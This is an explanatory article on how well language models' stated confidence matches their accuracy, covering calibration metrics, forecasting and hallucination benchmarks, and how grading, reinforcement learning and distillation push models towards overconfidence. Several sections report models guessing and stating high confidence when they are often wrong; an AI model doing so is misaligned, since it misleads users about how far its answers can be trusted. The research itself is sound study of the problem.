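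A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.068. But a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 51% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

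Temperature scaling could not calibrate the weakest models, which were right less than half the time, because it can move a single stated confidence of 90% towards 50% but never below it. Platt scaling, which adds an offset, reduced the ECE of the smallest Gemma 3 model on the science questions from 0.687 to 0.030. Byun and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042, averaged over their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. In both studies, Platt scaling changed neither the answers nor their ranking by confidence.

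In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a range for each that should contain the true value with 95% probability. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the same company. No model reached 45%. Developers do not publish the sizes of these models, so the researchers inferred them from each company's product range.

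Better estimates probably account for part of the difference between the two Claude models. Opus's median error was about 23% of the true value, and Haiku's was about 91%. Suppose the true figure is 30% and two models each give a range of 5 points either side of their estimate. The range around an estimate of 28% includes the true figure, and the range around 20% does not, although both models expressed the same confidence.

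The three studies are therefore compatible. Larger models are usually more accurate, but calibration improves only if confidence rises less than accuracy. In Shen's tests, accuracy rose by more than 50 points, while confidence had little room to rise. In the medical tests, accuracy never rose by more than 9 points across a family, and confidence often rose about as much. The effect of size also varied between families of image classifiers.

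None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capacity. Developers who build a larger model often also change the training text and the later stages of training. InternVL3 with 38 billion parameters was less accurate than the version with 8 billion, which suggests that more than size differed. Researchers cannot tell from finished models which of these changes determined their confidence, or how a larger model would behave if it were trained like the smaller one. To find out, they would have to train models of several sizes in the same way, or keep the model the same and change only its training.

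### Hard questions and confident errors

The difference between Shen's two tests fits a wider pattern. Michael and colleagues gave eleven models six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 points overall. But all except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. The overall figure therefore depends on how many hard questions the researchers included.

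LifeEval is a test designed to vary only difficulty. It gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the correct probability for each guess. For a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the true probability, but by less. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

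Forecasts test confidence on questions whose answers cannot be in the training data. Nel (2025) introduced KalshiBench in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Nel tested five models on 300 questions about events settled after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong when confidence was above 90% |
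|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident, and their most confident answers were wrong much more often than their stated confidence implied. Nel also reports ECEs from 0.120 for Claude to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but these are unreliable. The models were asked for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, so it almost certainly stated its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. The ECE calculation treated a "no" at 95% confidence as a 95% probability of "yes". Claude answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 probabilities below 50%, so part of its lead may come from following the format more closely. The table is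 more reliable because it uses confidence in the chosen answer.

*Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) examined the confidence of wrong answers from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. It measured confidence by agreement among ten attempts. In one task, a model had to guess from an artificial Reddit post whether the author was male or female. Accuracy was close to chance, but about 65% of the wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, had a confidence above 0.9, which means that all ten attempts agreed. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all ten would have agreed about once in 500 questions.

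The figure for Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was about 60%. On school mathematics problems, the same models were right about 95% of the time and had an ECE of around 0.04. High agreement was therefore justified on the mathematics problems but not on the posts, which often did not contain enough information to settle the answer. Agreement between attempts reflects how much probability a model assigns to an answer, which can be high even when the evidence is weak.

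### Longer reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning makes calibration worse. The clearest evidence that it does comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate how confident, from low to very high, the experts who wrote United Nations climate reports were in individual statements from those reports. The researchers changed only the model's reasoning budget, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). As the budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the experts' confidence rose from 6% to 21.3%.

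Accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a modest budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens. The comparison is well controlled, but it does not measure overconfidence as defined here, because a model can overestimate how sure climate scientists are and still accurately judge its own chance of being right.

Nel also concludes that reasoning harms calibration, mainly because GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning, had the highest ECE. The confusion over "yes" probabilities makes that figure unreliable. By average confidence minus accuracy, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by 14.8 points, slightly less than Qwen3-235B at 16.0. The comparison also could not isolate the effect of reasoning, because Nel did not test GPT-5.2 with less of it.

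Hobor and colleagues varied the effort of individual models from low to high. More effort led to wider ranges, but the ranges did not contain the true value significantly more often. Some models answered fewer questions at low effort, and the questions they did answer tended to be easier, which makes low effort look better than it was.

On LifeEval, reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Accuracy was almost the same, at 54.2% and 52.8%, so the difference came from the reasoning models' lower confidence, which averaged 53.5% compared with 66.5%. Unlike in Shen's tests, confidence itself differed between models. However, Michael and colleagues compared different models, and the chat group included older and smaller ones, so reasoning may not be the cause.

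These findings conflict less than they appear to. In Althoubi's experiments, turning on reasoning made a model's repeated errors more alike, which raises confidence when researchers measure it by how often the model's answers agree. The same model might still state lower confidence after working through a problem. The evidence does not support a general rule that longer reasoning makes language models overconfident.

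### Guessing and abstaining

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured whether models hold back when they lack an answer. Their test has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. Models cannot search the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers:

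hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

When the test appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, although its accuracy was only 16%. Higher accuracy therefore did not always come with a lower hallucination rate among the models of that time. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores do not describe the models of late 2026.

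The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer fully correctly, not among all the answers it gave. GPT-5 failed to give a fully correct answer to 61% of the questions, and its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered 49% of the whole test wrongly. The same calculation gives 22% for Haiku. Excluding partially correct answers, GPT-5 was right on about 44% of the questions it answered and Haiku on about 42%. Haiku made fewer errors because it answered far fewer questions, but its answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

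Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage models to guess. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded this way, and the other could give some credit for expressing uncertainty.

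They propose that tests state a confidence target t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is positive exactly when p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the target t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. On average, a model that is 95% likely to be right gains 0.5 points by answering, and one that is 80% likely to be right loses 1 point.

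The main score in AA-Omniscience follows the same principle. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which corresponds to a target of 50%. GPT-5 scored about −10, while a model that abstained from every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. The penalty discourages guessing, but on a test this hard it can also rank a useless model above most others.

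The grading argument explains why a model answers when its confidence is low, but not why it would state 90% confidence when its chance of being right is 40%. Kalai and colleagues analysed the incentives that tests create, but did not train models under different grading rules to measure the effect.

### Training after pretraining

Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing outputs that score well. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, but its confidence no longer closely matched its accuracy after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters without adding any, so greater capacity cannot explain the change.

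An invented example shows how a right-or-wrong reward can have this effect. Suppose the available evidence makes option A right with probability 40%, and B and C with 30% each. In pretraining, the loss is lowest when the model gives the options these probabilities. If it then samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), compared with 40% if it always chooses A. A right-or-wrong reward therefore pushes the probability the model gives A towards 100%, although A is still right only 40% of the time.

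Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its pretrained state, and many rewards come from human ratings. Michael and colleagues suggest that these ratings could also increase overconfidence if people prefer answers that sound certain.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from its own attempts with help from a copy of itself. The model being trained, called the student, sees only the question, while the copy, called the teacher, also sees useful information such as a correct solution. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's.

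Each response ends with a stated confidence. When the teacher has a correct solution, it assigns most of its probability to values near 100%. The student learns to output the same values, although it will not have the solution when people use it.

Zhang and colleagues changed the target for the confidence number and left the rest of the procedure alone. The student attempts each training question several times, and a program checks the answers. If three of eight attempts are right, the program writes 0.375 as the confidence for the student to learn. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on science questions, using two kinds of distillation:

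| Training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 |
| Teacher sees a model answer | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 |
| The same, with the new confidence target | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 |
| Teacher sees feedback on attempts | 80.6% | 93.5% | 0.157 |
| The same, with the new confidence target | 80.3% | 77.0% | 0.141 |

The new target changed stated confidence by up to 59 points and accuracy by less than one. This is strong evidence that the training target, not capacity, determined these models' stated confidence. But the method made the model underconfident by about 12 points with the first kind of distillation, and barely reduced the ECE with the second.

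Stated confidence rose after ordinary distillation in all eight combinations of model, task and method that the researchers report. Accuracy rose by more each time, so the gap between the two shrank. These results contradict the researchers' claim that ordinary distillation makes overconfidence worse.

They also applied the first kind of distillation to Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Under the ordinary procedure, average stated confidence stayed close to 100% at every size, but with the new target it rose and fell with accuracy. The confidence the models learned to state therefore depended on the target across this range of sizes.

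Other researchers have added a penalty for miscalibration to the reward in reinforcement learning. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on the science questions, one such method had an ECE of 0.143, compared with 0.169 for standard reinforcement learning, but its accuracy was 65.8% instead of 74.5%. Changing the confidence target avoided this drop in accuracy.

With the new target, the 8-billion-parameter model also matched much larger commercial models on the science questions, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The comparison favors the small model because it had trained on the same type of question and because the Brier score improves with accuracy as well as calibration.

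The model's confidence was still far from its accuracy on a task it had not trained for. After training on the use of software tools, its ECE on chemistry questions was 0.358, compared with 0.599 after ordinary distillation.
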